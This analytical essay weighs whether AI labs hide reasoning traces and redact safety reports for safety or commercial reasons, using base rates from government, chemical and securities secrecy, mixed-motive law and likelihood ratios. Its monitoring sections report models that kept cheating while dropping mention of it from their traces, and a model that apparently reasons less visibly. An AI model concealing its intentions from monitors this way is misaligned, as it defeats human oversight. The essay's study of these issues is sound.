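Outsiders can also test the safety reason by asking for old traces. Open models catch up with closed ones at hacking within months, and many of them show their traces in full, so traces from a two-year-old model can hardly add to the danger. OpenAI could publish o1's traces on a set of test questions, which would avoid exposing users' conversations. A refusal would show that present danger was not the reason, but it would not prove that OpenAI was protecting sales, because the traces' commercial value must also have fallen.

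A lab might also be able to show the traces while making them less useful to copiers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a method that slightly changes how the model chooses its words so that a student model trained on the text learns less. On two mathematics tests, the original model kept its accuracy, while students trained on the altered traces did significantly worse than students trained on ordinary ones. The method might fail against a copier who adds reinforcement learning, and traces altered to mislead students may be less reliable for auditors. Still, a lab could test the method on hacking, and a lab that dismissed it without testing it would look less sincere.

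Most labs have compromised by publishing summaries of the reasoning traces. OpenAI's figures show that copiers can still get much of the model's skill from summaries. Summaries may also leave out the sentence an auditor needs, because the model that writes them has no information about what the auditor is looking for.

### The case for hiding traces to keep them honest

The monitoring reason for hiding traces is separate from the concern about copying. Staff can learn from a trace only if the model has no incentive to make it look good. If millions of people read the traces, some will complain about offensive or foolish passages, and the lab will be tempted to train the model to write nicer traces. The model may then learn to leave out its bad intentions without giving them up. A lab that hides the traces has less reason to train the model this way.

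DeepSeek's R1 model is evidence that this pressure is real. DeepSeek made the model's traces public in January 2025. During training, it had rewarded the model for keeping each trace in one language, which made the traces easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance. It had also checked the traces for harmful content, which OpenAI had said it would avoid doing.

Training of this kind can also do the damage that OpenAI feared. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. The model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then discussed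 fewer shortcuts openly, but more often took them without saying so. Counting only the shortcuts it discussed would have made the model look much better behaved than it was. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

These results are a good reason not to train the traces but a weaker reason to hide them, because a lab can show a trace without training it. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with its open gpt-oss models, whose traces anyone can read. It said that it had not directly trained those traces, so that they would remain useful for monitoring, and advised developers not to show them unfiltered to ordinary users. Google's accident happened long after Google had begun showing customers summaries instead of Gemini's traces, so secrecy did not protect the traces from training pressure. Outsiders know about the mistake only because Google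 reported it.

The monitoring argument is therefore stronger for a mass product such as ChatGPT, where raw text could upset users and cause a scandal, than for a bank that wants to audit an agent and has agreed to accept ugly prose. Baker and colleagues suggested that labs could leave the original trace untrained and use a separate model to prepare a clean version for users. That is a sound reason to offer summaries by default, but it doesn't explain why a professional customer cannot ask for the original.

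### GPT-6 Astra's unwritten reasoning

If a lab hides traces mainly to keep them useful for monitoring, it should also care whether its next model writes them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper signed by more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity. The researchers asked developers to measure how well people can monitor a model through its traces, publish the results, and consider them when training and releasing models. They did not ask labs to show every user the traces. The paper's first two authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, later worked at OpenAI and were among the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026.

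GPT-6 Astra is a test case for that request. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance also makes it reveal less of its thinking. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) describes safety researchers who believe that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Neither OpenAI's staff nor its customers can read reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

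Astra is an unusually informative case because monitoring and competition favor different choices. Reasoning that a model doesn't write down is harder to monitor but also harder to copy. A lab would be reluctant to use such a technique if it put monitoring first, but not if it put secrecy or performance first. On its face, Astra is evidence against monitoring being OpenAI's main reason for hiding reasoning traces.

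OpenAI seems to have adopted the technique for performance, and nobody has shown that it wanted to hinder copiers. A more capable model may also need fewer written steps to solve the same problem. Astra evidently still writes traces worth stealing, since OpenAI built its November defences partly because its attacking models had extracted them so easily. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the 2025 paper and has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor, according to Constantin.

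OpenAI has also used its hidden traces for safety work. In 2024 it described monitoring them as an option for the future, and by 2026 it listed monitoring among the layers of its safety system. It has also studied how well its models can control what they write in their traces, and found it reassuring that they are bad at it. Monitoring was therefore a real reason for secrecy, even if OpenAI gave it up in part when performance was at stake. The European Commission's AI Office may be able to judge this better than the public can, because, as Constantin notes, the EU's code of practice has developers file a report with the office containing what the paper asked for. The most useful parts of that report would be a comparison of Astra with its predecessor and any discussion of the trade-off from before the release.

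The tests so far show that competition is a real motive, but they don't show that either safety reason is a pretext. The table gives the result of each test, and some entries are judgments about evidence that nobody has produced yet.

| Test | Finding | Which way it points | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reason change? | OpenAI named competition in 2024; it stressed dangerous skills once its models had them | Competition at the start, with a safety reason that may have become genuine later | Moderately |
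| Does hiding exact traces limit copied hacking skill? | Yes, by 7.8 to 9.8 points with the largest budget; ordinary programming shows a similar gap | Neither way, because it protects safety and sales alike | Hardly at all |
| Whom do the contract terms exclude? | Anyone building a substitute for OpenAI's models, however good their safeguards | Competition as one motive | Strongly |
| Do labs also hide traces on harmless subjects? | Yes, except for a few samples | Away from fear of hacking; monitoring, cost or competition would explain it | Moderately |
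| Do vetted researchers get the traces? | Some do, if the lab invites them | Away from embarrassment; silent on competition | Weakly |
| Do customers with a special need get them? | Anthropic sent such customers to its sales team in 2025; auditors have no general right to them | Slightly towards competition | Weakly |
| Would a delay suffice? | Probably, for hacking, once open models have caught up | Away from present danger, if a lab refuses to release old traces | Not yet tested |
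| Would a summary or altered trace suffice? | Summaries leave copiers 73 to 80 per cent of the score; altered traces have worked on mathematics | Towards a real copying problem, but not towards either motive for solving it | Weakly |
| Does training spoil the traces? | Yes, in OpenAI's experiment and Google's accident | Towards a sincere monitoring reason, though more for leaving traces untrained than for hiding them | Moderately |
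| Does the lab protect monitoring when that is costly? | OpenAI monitors traces, but Astra appears to write less of its reasoning down | Away from monitoring as the leading reason | Weakly, while the facts remain in dispute |

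## How often secrecy claims fail when someone checks

The evidence about hidden traces is not conclusive, so an outsider's judgment will depend partly on how common pretexts are. If labs almost never gave false safety reasons, a few suspicious signs should not persuade anyone that one of them had. Nobody has counted false reasons at AI labs. But in some older fields, people who could read the hidden material have recorded how often secrecy claims held up, and outsiders can use those figures as a starting point.

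### Government secrets on appeal

Anyone may ask an American agency to declassify a particular document. If the agency refuses, the requester can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come mostly from agencies that classify documents, including the State and Defense departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They can read the whole document, and only the President can overrule them.

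According to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017), ISCAP reviewed more than 2,400 documents between 1996 and fiscal year 2015 and released more text from over 1,800 of them, about three in four. The table also includes an earlier running total from FAS's *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*, two years of results from ISCAP (2019), and the most recent figures, from the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) by ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system.

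| Period | Documents | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,195 decisions, from 1996 | 1,195 | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| 1996 to fiscal 2015, including those above | Over 2,400 | 29% | 46% | 25% |
| Fiscal 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

The yearly figures vary widely because the panel decides so few appeals. In fiscal 2024 it decided 14, and one of them, about Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War, covered 18 of the 33 documents. A different decision on that appeal alone could have changed the results for more than half of the year's documents.

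The appeals behind these figures are far from a random sample, so the figures don't show that agencies wrongly classify three documents in four. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) describes how a small group of researchers dominates the process. Experienced researchers presumably appeal when they expect to win. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the office's director writes that more than half of the roughly 1,200 waiting appeals exist because an agency missed a deadline, so many appeals don't follow a considered refusal.

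The documents are also old. In fiscal 2024 the panel released papers about American involvement in Laos in 1961. The official who classified them may have been right at the time, and the danger may have passed since. But ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* records that in 2026 the panel still upheld the secrecy of a telegram from 1963 because it concerned human intelligence.

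Partial releases were the most common result over the panel's first two decades, and they are even harder to interpret. The agency may have withheld forty harmless pages to protect one name, or it may have been right to withhold nearly everything except a date that the panel restored.

### Chemicals

In 2005 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that about 95 per cent of the notices chemical companies send the EPA before making a new chemical contained information they claimed was confidential. The EPA challenged only about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those. The withdrawals are weak evidence about the other claims, because the EPA mostly challenged claims it already thought were improper.

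Hampshire Research Associates, a contractor, carried out a broader audit for the EPA in 1992, and GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* gives its main figures. Between September 1990 and May 1991, EPA staff reviewed 351 health and safety studies from chemical companies and challenged the secrecy claims in 77 (22 per cent). In every case, the company amended its claim. All 12 industry commentators were sceptical of the audit's conclusions.

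The 22 per cent figure is a share of studies, not of claims. Denison (2010) writes in *Worse than we thought* that the EPA challenged every secrecy claim attached to the submissions it examined. If so, the other 274 studies may have carried no claim, in which case the failure rate among claims was 100 per cent. The law also gave health and safety studies little protection, so there is little reason to expect the same result for a manufacturing process.

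The auditors found evidence that some secrecy claims were meant to conceal and others were made out of habit. One company reported a substantial health risk but kept its own name and the chemical's name secret. When the EPA asked why, the company said that the effect was "highly unusual" and that it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern". That is a worry about reputation, which the law did not protect. But companies also marked as confidential some information that had already appeared in newspapers and corporate annual reports. A company gains nothing by hiding what is already public, so these claims look more like the result of routinely marking everything confidential.

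Since the 2016 reform the EPA has had to review claims routinely, so the cases it reviews are much closer to a random sample than the appeals panel's. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases received up to April 2025. Of the 10,693 cases with a final decision, the EPA approved every claim in 6,483 (61 per cent), denied every claim in 3,042 (28 per cent) and split 1,168 (11 per cent). Companies withdrew all their claims in another 573.

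About 39 per cent of the decided cases failed at least in part. But when EDF, the environmental group where Denison worked, examined the first 667 decisions, it found that the EPA had approved 91 per cent in whole and another 6 per cent in part. The mix of cases has changed since then, the reviewers may have become stricter, and since 2021 the EPA has counted a filing about several chemicals as several cases, so the higher failure rate probably doesn't mean that companies became four times as dishonest. A claim can also fail because the company left out required paperwork. A failure rate depends on the reviewer as well as on the people making the claims. EDF complained that the early approvals came with the same boilerplate explanation 608 times, which suggests that some of the reviews may not have been very thorough.

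Companies also claim secrecy more often when claiming is easy. Until 1982 the EPA required companies to justify secrecy claims for new chemicals when they made them, and about 70 per cent of notices concealed the chemical's identity. After the EPA dropped that requirement, the share rose to 92 per cent by 1990. Under a different law, which required justification with each claim and punished false claims, companies made 23 trade secret claims on more than 70,000 forms in 1988. Denison regards the contrast as proof of overclaiming. Part of the difference is probably due to the forms, which covered a fixed list of well-known chemicals and let companies hide very little besides the chemical's name.

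### Company contracts

Companies listed in the United States must publish contracts that matter to investors, but they may black out immaterial passages whose publication would hurt them competitively. Researchers generally can't read those passages, so they look at what happened in the market instead.

Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, examined how shares traded when companies redacted information. Share dealers sell at slightly higher prices than they buy, and part of that gap protects them against better-informed customers. When companies redacted, this part of the gap widened, fewer shares were on offer near the current price, and fewer changed hands. Investors evidently thought that somebody else knew something useful. Companies in competitive industries redacted more, as expected if they were protecting secrets from rivals. Loss-making companies also redacted more,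 perhaps to hide bad news or because struggling companies have more to fear from rivals.

In *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, Bao, Kim and Su (2022) found a way to separate these motives. Short sellers make money when a share price falls, so they probably expect bad news if they are betting against a company more heavily than its ordinary characteristics would predict. Bao and colleagues sorted companies' redaction requests by the size of this excess, called residual short interest, and then followed each company's profits and share price.

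A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that companies' requests to redact contracts were followed by worse results and a greater risk of a share price crash within a year if short interest was high when they were made. Requests made when short interest was low were followed by better results. The post concludes that companies in the first group were often hiding bad news, while those in the second were protecting valuable information. Heavily shorted companies tend to do badly anyway, so the fair comparison is with equally shorted companies that redacted nothing. The method also compares only group averages, so it can't show which contract conceals bad news or what share of all redactions do.

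Until 2019, a company that wanted to redact part of a contract had to send the full text to the Securities and Exchange Commission and ask permission. Now it can redact first, and the commission's staff may ask to see the full text later. *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) found that companies redacted more often after the change and that trading by insiders, such as executives, became more pronounced. Share prices did not take noticeably longer to reflect the news. The change in insiders' trading matters because companies are allowed to redact only immaterial information, and knowing it should give insiders no advantage.

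Some of the additional redactions were probably legitimate, since asking permission took lawyers' time and a company might not have bothered for a minor secret. Even so, the change is a reason for concern about AI labs, because California's SB 53 also lets them redact without prior approval.

### The accident report in *United States v. Reynolds*

In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian engineers whose widows sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force replied that the aircraft had been on a highly secret mission and that releasing the report would harm national security. It would not let even the trial judge read the report, so he ruled for the widows.

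In 1953 the Supreme Court reversed that judgment by six votes to three, without reading the report either. It held that a judge should not insist on seeing a document once the circumstances show a reasonable danger that it would expose military secrets. It pointed out that the widows could question the surviving crew instead. The widows settled for less than the judge had awarded them.

One engineer's daughter found the declassified report online in 2000. It contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. The investigators had written that the bomber was unsafe to fly because the Air Force had not made the engine changes its own orders required to prevent fires. Nobody had properly briefed the civilians on how to escape.

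The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud, but a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against them in *Herring v. United States* (2005). The families had to prove deliberate deceit, and the judges thought the Air Force's statements could reasonably be read as a true claim about the bomber and its mission rather than about the equipment. The report did name the squadron and mention the altitude at which the aircraft had to operate. An official in the early Cold War could honestly have thought such details might help the Soviet Union.

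The families' explanation is still plausible, since the report exposed negligence that the Air Force had reason to hide. But officials could have had both motives, and the ruling in *Herring* doesn't establish which one moved them. At the least, the Air Force claimed too much, because it could have removed a few lines and handed over the findings about the engines. If a judge had read the report privately in 1950 and asked which lines were dangerous, that might have prevented the dispute fifty years later.

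*Reynolds* also shows a weakness in all the rates above. In any statistics compiled before 2000, this claim would have counted as a success.

### A starting estimate for AI labs

None of these fields is quite like AI. Chemical companies and listed companies say that disclosure would hurt them commercially, and critics suspect that they want to avoid embarrassment. AI labs say that disclosure would be dangerous, and critics usually suspect that they are protecting their commercial interests. Government classification is closer to the AI case because officials also cite danger, but its figures come from the least representative sample.

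A claim can also be rejected without having been a pretext. People who hold secrets usually have more to fear from releasing too much than too little, so even honest people will overclaim. Denison notes that EPA staff faced criminal penalties for wrongly disclosing a company's secrets, while the company faced none for a false claim. A lab employee could lose their job for letting a dangerous paragraph through, but hardly anyone gets into trouble for an unnecessary redaction.

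An outsider therefore needs three numbers to estimate what share of secrecy claims are pretexts. Let *f* be the share of claims that a careful reader of the hidden material would reject. Let *b* be the share of those rejected claims that were pretexts, rather than mistakes, caution or habit. A sound claim can also be a pretext, if a lab withholds something dangerous only to keep it from rivals. Let *g* be the share of sound claims that are pretexts. The share of pretexts among all claims is then *f* × *b* + (1 − *f*) × *g*.

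| Number | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*, claims a reader would reject | 10% | 40% | The EPA's early decisions and its results up to 2025 |
| *b*, rejected claims that were pretexts | 10% | 50% | Judgment |
| *g*, sound claims that were pretexts | 2% | 15% | Judgment |
| All claims that were pretexts | 3% | 29% | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02, and 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.15 |

*b* must be above zero, because the 1992 audit found claims that companies had made to avoid embarrassment. It is unlikely to be far above half, because many claims fail through carelessness or honest disagreement, and many decisions have mixed motives. The strongest reason to keep *g* low is that labs can admit to a commercial motive, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done, without losing the right to keep the secret. They therefore need a cover story less than an employer accused of discrimination does.

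A defensible starting estimate is therefore between 3 and 30 per cent, with 10 per cent as a reasonable middle figure. The odds at the top of that range are about fourteen times the odds at the bottom, so two careful people could start at opposite ends and need strong evidence before they agreed. Knowing the failure rate *f* exactly would narrow the range only a little. If *f* were known to be 30 per cent, the range would still run from about 4 to 26 per cent, because most of the uncertainty is about motive, which none of these reviewers measured.

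Some features of a claim justify starting nearer one end of the range. If a lab gives its reason in a footnote, with no penalty for falsehood and no outside reader, it is in much the same position as the chemical companies after 1982, and an outsider might start at 20 per cent. The starting estimate should be lower if the lab has certified its reason to a regulator who can read the full text. An outsider should not raise the estimate merely because the case looks suspicious, since the suspicious details belong with the evidence and using them here too would count them twice.

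The only direct evidence from an AI lab comes from METR, which examined five redactions in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report and rejected none outright. If the true rejection rate were 45 per cent, a run of five without a rejection would still happen about one time in twenty. This small sample from one company therefore rules out only a very high failure rate.

### Using the securities method on labs

Researchers could replace some of these guesses by adapting Bao and colleagues' method. Short interest in Google's shares would reveal almost nothing about one safety report, so they would need another sign of pressure, such as whether the lab already faced a lawsuit, an official inquiry or prominent criticism on the subject when it redacted the passage. If labs redact only because of danger, bad news that was safe to publish should be no more common in passages they removed under pressure than in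 those they removed in calm periods.

The researchers would collect redactions for which the lab cited safety, record the date and the pressure at the time, and wait until somebody could read the text. Two readers who didn't know which group a passage belonged to would decide whether it contained anything useful to an attacker and whether it made the lab look bad. The researchers would then compare the share of passages in each group that were embarrassing but harmless. They must check for harmlessness because, as with Alder's safety studies, the embarrassing passages may also be the dangerous ones.

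The smaller the difference they hope to find between the two shares, the more redactions they need. If the shares are *p* and *q*, they need about 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)² redactions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

| Harmless bad news in calm periods | Under pressure | Redactions needed in each group |
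|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 29 |
| 20% | 40% | 79 |
| 20% | 30% | 291 |

These figures hold only if each redaction is decided independently, which is unlikely when the same people redact a whole report in one week. Suppose each report contains five redactions and the correlation between redactions in the same report is 0.3. The researchers then have to multiply the sample by 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. The middle row becomes 174 redactions in each group, from about 35 reports, so the study would need 70 reports. No single lab publishes that many. If ten labs each published four redacted reports a year, collecting 70 would take almost two years, or longer if few of them appeared under pressure.

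Relying on leaks and lawsuits to reveal the hidden text would bias the comparison, because leakers and plaintiffs' lawyers look for embarrassing passages, especially at labs already in trouble. Such a study would find plenty of concealed bad news at labs under pressure even if pressure didn't change how labs redacted. The researchers need randomly chosen passages. California's attorney general could supply them by requesting the unredacted texts that SB 53 requires developers to keep. Or labs could agree to let a reviewer unredact a random sample after, say, two years, when much of the danger should have faded.

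A smaller study could at least improve the estimate of *f*. A reviewer with access would read a random sample of redactions from several labs and count those that the stated reason did not justify. If the first 29 were all justified, the reviewer could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in ten of the labs' redactions are unjustified.

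## Weighing the evidence when motives are mixed

A sample of redactions could show how common pretexts are, but not whether a particular lab has given one. To judge that, an outsider has to weigh the evidence about that lab, which often suggests more than one motive. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, although it had lobbied against the law the year before. Fortune (2026) cited an expert who thought OpenAI might want to prevent a catastrophe, and that the request might also hold back its competitors. Both motives could be real, and what an outsider can fairly conclude depends on how they combined.

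### Four ways for two motives to combine

Verstein (2018), in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, gives each motive a strength, where 1 is just enough to make somebody act. Nobody can measure motives like this, but the idea helps separate four situations that people often confuse. The table applies it, with invented strengths, to a lab with both a safety reason and a commercial reason for secrecy.

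| What would have led to secrecy | Safety | Commerce | Employment scheme | Same-decision test | European main-purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 1.2 | 0.3 | Not a pretext | Lab wins | Lab wins |
| Commerce alone | 0.3 | 1.2 | Pretext | Lab loses | Lab loses |
| Either one | 1.2 | 1.5 | Not a pretext | Lab wins | Lab loses |
| Only both together | 0.6 | 0.7 | Not a pretext | Lab loses | Lab loses |

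Under the employment scheme, the outsider has to prove that safety was not a true reason for the decision. If safety and commerce were each enough to make the lab keep the secret, removing either motive would not have changed the decision, yet something must have caused it. Bavli (2021), in *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law*, avoids this puzzle with a test from accident law. A factor counts as a cause if it belongs to some set of factors that was enough to produce the result and would not have been enough without it. Safety passes this test if it would have been enough by itself, but fails if only commerce would have been enough, because adding a weak safety concern changes nothing. Only when safety fails the test is it a pretext, even if people at the lab mentioned it sincerely.

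The same-decision test is harsher on a lab that needed both motives. The lab would have published without the commercial motive, so it loses, even though its safety concern was genuine and the decision depended on it. The European test depends on which motive was stronger, so the lab would win in the last two rows if safety were the stronger motive. In antitrust and trade law, identifying which of the four situations applies doesn't settle the case, because judges mainly examine whether the measure itself is justified.

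The rule for race and sex discrimination, which the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Univ. of Tex. Southwestern Med. Ctr. v. Nassar* (2013), is stricter still, because one bad motive among several is enough to violate it. Almost every secret an AI lab keeps would fail this rule, since few labs are indifferent to their competitors.

The outcome also depends on who has to prove whether a motive made the difference. In *Gross v. FBL Fin. Servs*, a 2009 age discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court left that burden on the worker even when motives were mixed. In *Mt. Healthy*, the school board had to prove that the improper motive had made no difference. If nobody can tell what a lab would have done without its commercial motive, the lab wins under the *Gross* rule and loses under the *Mt. Healthy* rule.

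An organisation's decision to keep something secret can depend on two motives even if each person who supports it has only one. Suppose that five executives vote on whether to publish a model's weights. Two vote for secrecy because they fear misuse, one votes for it because of competitors, and two vote to publish. Secrecy wins three to two, but would have lost if either motive had been missing. Each of the three could truthfully give a single reason, so an outsider who interviewed only one of them would misunderstand the decision.

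Secrecy is hardest for outsiders to explain correctly when safety concerns or commercial interests would each have produced it on their own. Both motives leave genuine evidence, such as alarming test results and worried emails from sales staff. Outsiders would normally test a motive by checking whether the secrecy ended when the motive was absent, but here the other motive keeps it going. A lab that still publishes nothing after the danger has passed therefore seems to have cared only about money. If the model loses its commercial value first, the lab seems to have cared only about safety. Outsiders would need to see the secrecy continue in both situations to tell that either motive was enough, and an old model usually becomes less dangerous and less valuable at about the same time.

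A lab that kept something secret only for commercial reasons still has an incentive to say that safety concerns alone would have led it to do the same, and Bavli notes how easily an employer can contrive a legitimate explanation. Without internal documents, an outsider may be able to show that commercial reasons would have been enough for the lab to choose secrecy, but should not claim that safety concerns would not have been enough.

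### From signs to odds

A single sign is rarely conclusive, so an outsider needs a way to combine several. A sign's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the sign is if the reason is a pretext than if it is sincere. A reason is sincere here if it contributed to the decision, even if commercial motives did too. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and Evidence*, give the standard rule, which is to multiply the odds of pretext before the evidence by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it.

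A hypothetical lab, Birch, withholds a model's weights because they could help someone make a biological weapon. A regulator suggests that Birch train a version without the dangerous biology and release that instead. Birch refuses without trying it and says it is really worried about hacking. Later it publishes a test in which the model, with its safeguards removed, finds software flaws that no open model can find.

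To set each ratio, the outsider estimates how often a sincere lab would show the same sign and how often a lab with a pretext would. It helps to imagine 100 labs of each kind. These numbers are guesses, chosen to show the method.

| Sign | Of 100 labs with a pretext | Of 100 sincere labs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its reason | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| Refused a milder measure | 60 | 20 | 3 |
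| Published a test supporting the danger | 20 | 50 | 0.4 |

Sincere labs change their reasons fairly often, because they learn new facts. OpenAI says the earliest activity it saw in a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning was in early July 2026. A company that discovered such a campaign could honestly give a reason for secrecy that it had not given in June. When a change follows a dated discovery like this, the ratio should be close to 1. If the only new fact is that somebody has refuted the first reason, the ratio might be 5.

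A sincere lab may also refuse a milder measure because it costs too much or has already failed. The 20 in the table is an average across two kinds of sincere lab. Perhaps 10 in 100 would refuse among labs that would choose secrecy only for safety, and 30 in 100 among labs that would also have chosen it for commercial reasons alone. If the two kinds are equally common, the average is 20. An outsider who counted only the first kind would get a ratio of 6 instead of 3.

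The published test counts in Birch's favour because people who fear a danger tend to measure it. Its likelihood ratio should be closer to 1 if a lab that worried only about rivals would also have wanted the test, as with OpenAI's experiment on copying from exact traces.

Suppose the outsider starts at 30 per cent, the top of the range suggested by older secrecy claims. The odds of a pretext are then 3 to 7. Multiplying by 2, 3 and 0.4 gives odds of 7.2 to 7, or about 51 per cent. Under the usual civil standard, the outsider could announce that Birch's reason was a pretext.

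But this counts much of the evidence twice. A model without dangerous biology would have met Birch's first objection, so Birch changed its reason in order to refuse this milder measure. Any lab that refused would have needed a new reason, whether or not it was sincere. Once we know about the refusal, the change of reason therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The two signs then have a combined ratio of 3 instead of 6, which lowers the odds to 3.6 to 7, a probability of about 34 per cent.

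The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes a Los Angeles prosecutor who won a conviction with the same mistake. At the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery, he asked a mathematician to multiply the probabilities of six features of the robbers, and calculated that only one couple in 12 million would have them all. But two of the features were a beard and a moustache, which many men have together. Nobody had a reliable source for the separate probabilities either. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

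Before multiplying likelihood ratios, an outsider should group the signs that probably have the same cause and count each group as one piece of evidence. For example, haste could explain some of the signs in the Department of War's treatment of Anthropic, so those should be grouped together.

Another mistake is to confuse the probability of the evidence with the probability of a pretext. If only 5 in 100 sincere labs would leave some sign, that does not make a lab that leaves it 95 per cent likely to have a pretext. If every lab with a pretext would leave the sign, such a lab is 20 times as likely to leave it as a sincere one. An initial estimate of 10 per cent that the lab has a pretext would then rise to about 69 per cent.

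Most legal scholars reject this way of reasoning about trials, and some object that the numbers are subjective. The numbers are still guesses after they are multiplied, but an outsider can partly deal with this by trying a range of values. If Birch's two overlapping signs were worth between 2 and 5 together, the probability of a pretext would be between 26 and 46 per cent. Starting at 10 per cent instead of 30, with the signs worth 3, would give 12 per cent. All these figures are below half, so the outsider can say, without defending any exact number, that the evidence does not show that Birch's reason was probably a pretext.

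Mortera and Dawid note that forensic experts often report only the likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to the court. Outsiders could similarly publish that the evidence multiplies by 1.2 the odds that Birch's safety reason is a pretext. Readers can apply that figure to their own starting odds, whether or not they trust the lab.

### Errors and how to spot them

Hindsight makes a sincere but mistaken fear look like a pretext. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 is easy to mock now that we know the model did little harm. An argument that a lab's fear was a pretext makes this error if it depends on facts that nobody had when the lab decided. Outsiders can check by removing every later fact and seeing whether the argument still holds.

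Outsiders can also easily mistake bad drafting for bad faith. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards to stop models with a high hacking risk from going rogue, and that the group saw no sign of these. OpenAI said that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also act independently for long periods. Near the beginning of the model's safety report, OpenAI announced that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

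This dispute was about a safety promise rather than a secret, but stated reasons for secrecy raise the same problem. Careless wording should hurt a lab about as often as it helps, so an outsider can collect the ambiguous passages in a lab's documents and check whether the lab always prefers the reading that suits it. An email that used the narrower reading before anyone had tested the model would support OpenAI's case much more than a clarification published with the release.

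Comparisons between a lab's decisions become misleading when somebody searches for inconsistent ones. Suppose that any two decisions by a sincere lab have a 10 per cent chance of looking inconsistent for an innocent reason. Somebody who checks 20 independent pairs then has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that looks inconsistent. The consistent pairs count in the lab's favour, because it may have no pretexts at all. Searching a DNA database is different. Mortera and Dawid show that it slightly strengthens the case against the only person who matches, because it rules out other suspects and somebody must be guilty. An article that presents one striking comparison between a lab's decisions may mislead readers if it doesn't say how many its author tried. Authors can avoid this by choosing the comparisons before they look at the results and publishing them all.

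A lab's silence can be weak evidence that its safety reasons are a pretext. For its report on risks at four labs in early 2026, METR let companies withdraw at any stage, for any reason, without telling the public. They could also remove private information, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. Readers therefore can't infer that a company missing from such a report had something to hide, or that a report with no note about removals is complete. If 90% of labs with a pretext and 80% of sincere labs would ignore a journalist's email, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. Critics who can't name an answer that would have made them less suspicious are probably treating silence as guilt.

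A sincere employee may not speak for the company. Trevor Murray, the plaintiff in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), was a research strategist at a securities firm who had to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew the reports, and UBS fired him soon afterwards. A client could have had good reason to trust Murray and still been wrong to assume that the firm shared his aims. Similarly, a safety researcher who says "we hide this because it is dangerous" may be describing only the safety team's view. An outsider should check whether the researcher took part in the decision and whether the company has followed the safety team's advice when doing so was expensive.

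The last error, which favours the lab, is accepting a safety reason because the subject is technical. People who do this sometimes cite the lab's expertise instead of its measurements. Outsiders can instead give the lab's evidence partial weight. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's evidence that some accidental training on reasoning traces had done little damage. It concluded that this evidence removed 80 per cent of the extra worry the accident would otherwise have caused. Readers without technical training can still ask what the test would have shown if there were no danger, and whether the lab compared its model with anything people can already use.

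### What an outsider can publish

Outsiders could grade a lab's stated reasons for secrecy on a scale, because a choice between "honest" and "lying" is too crude for most of this evidence. METR did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, sorting its objections into minor, significant and critical ones. It agreed that the overall risk was very low, but was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests.

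| Conclusion | Evidence needed | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
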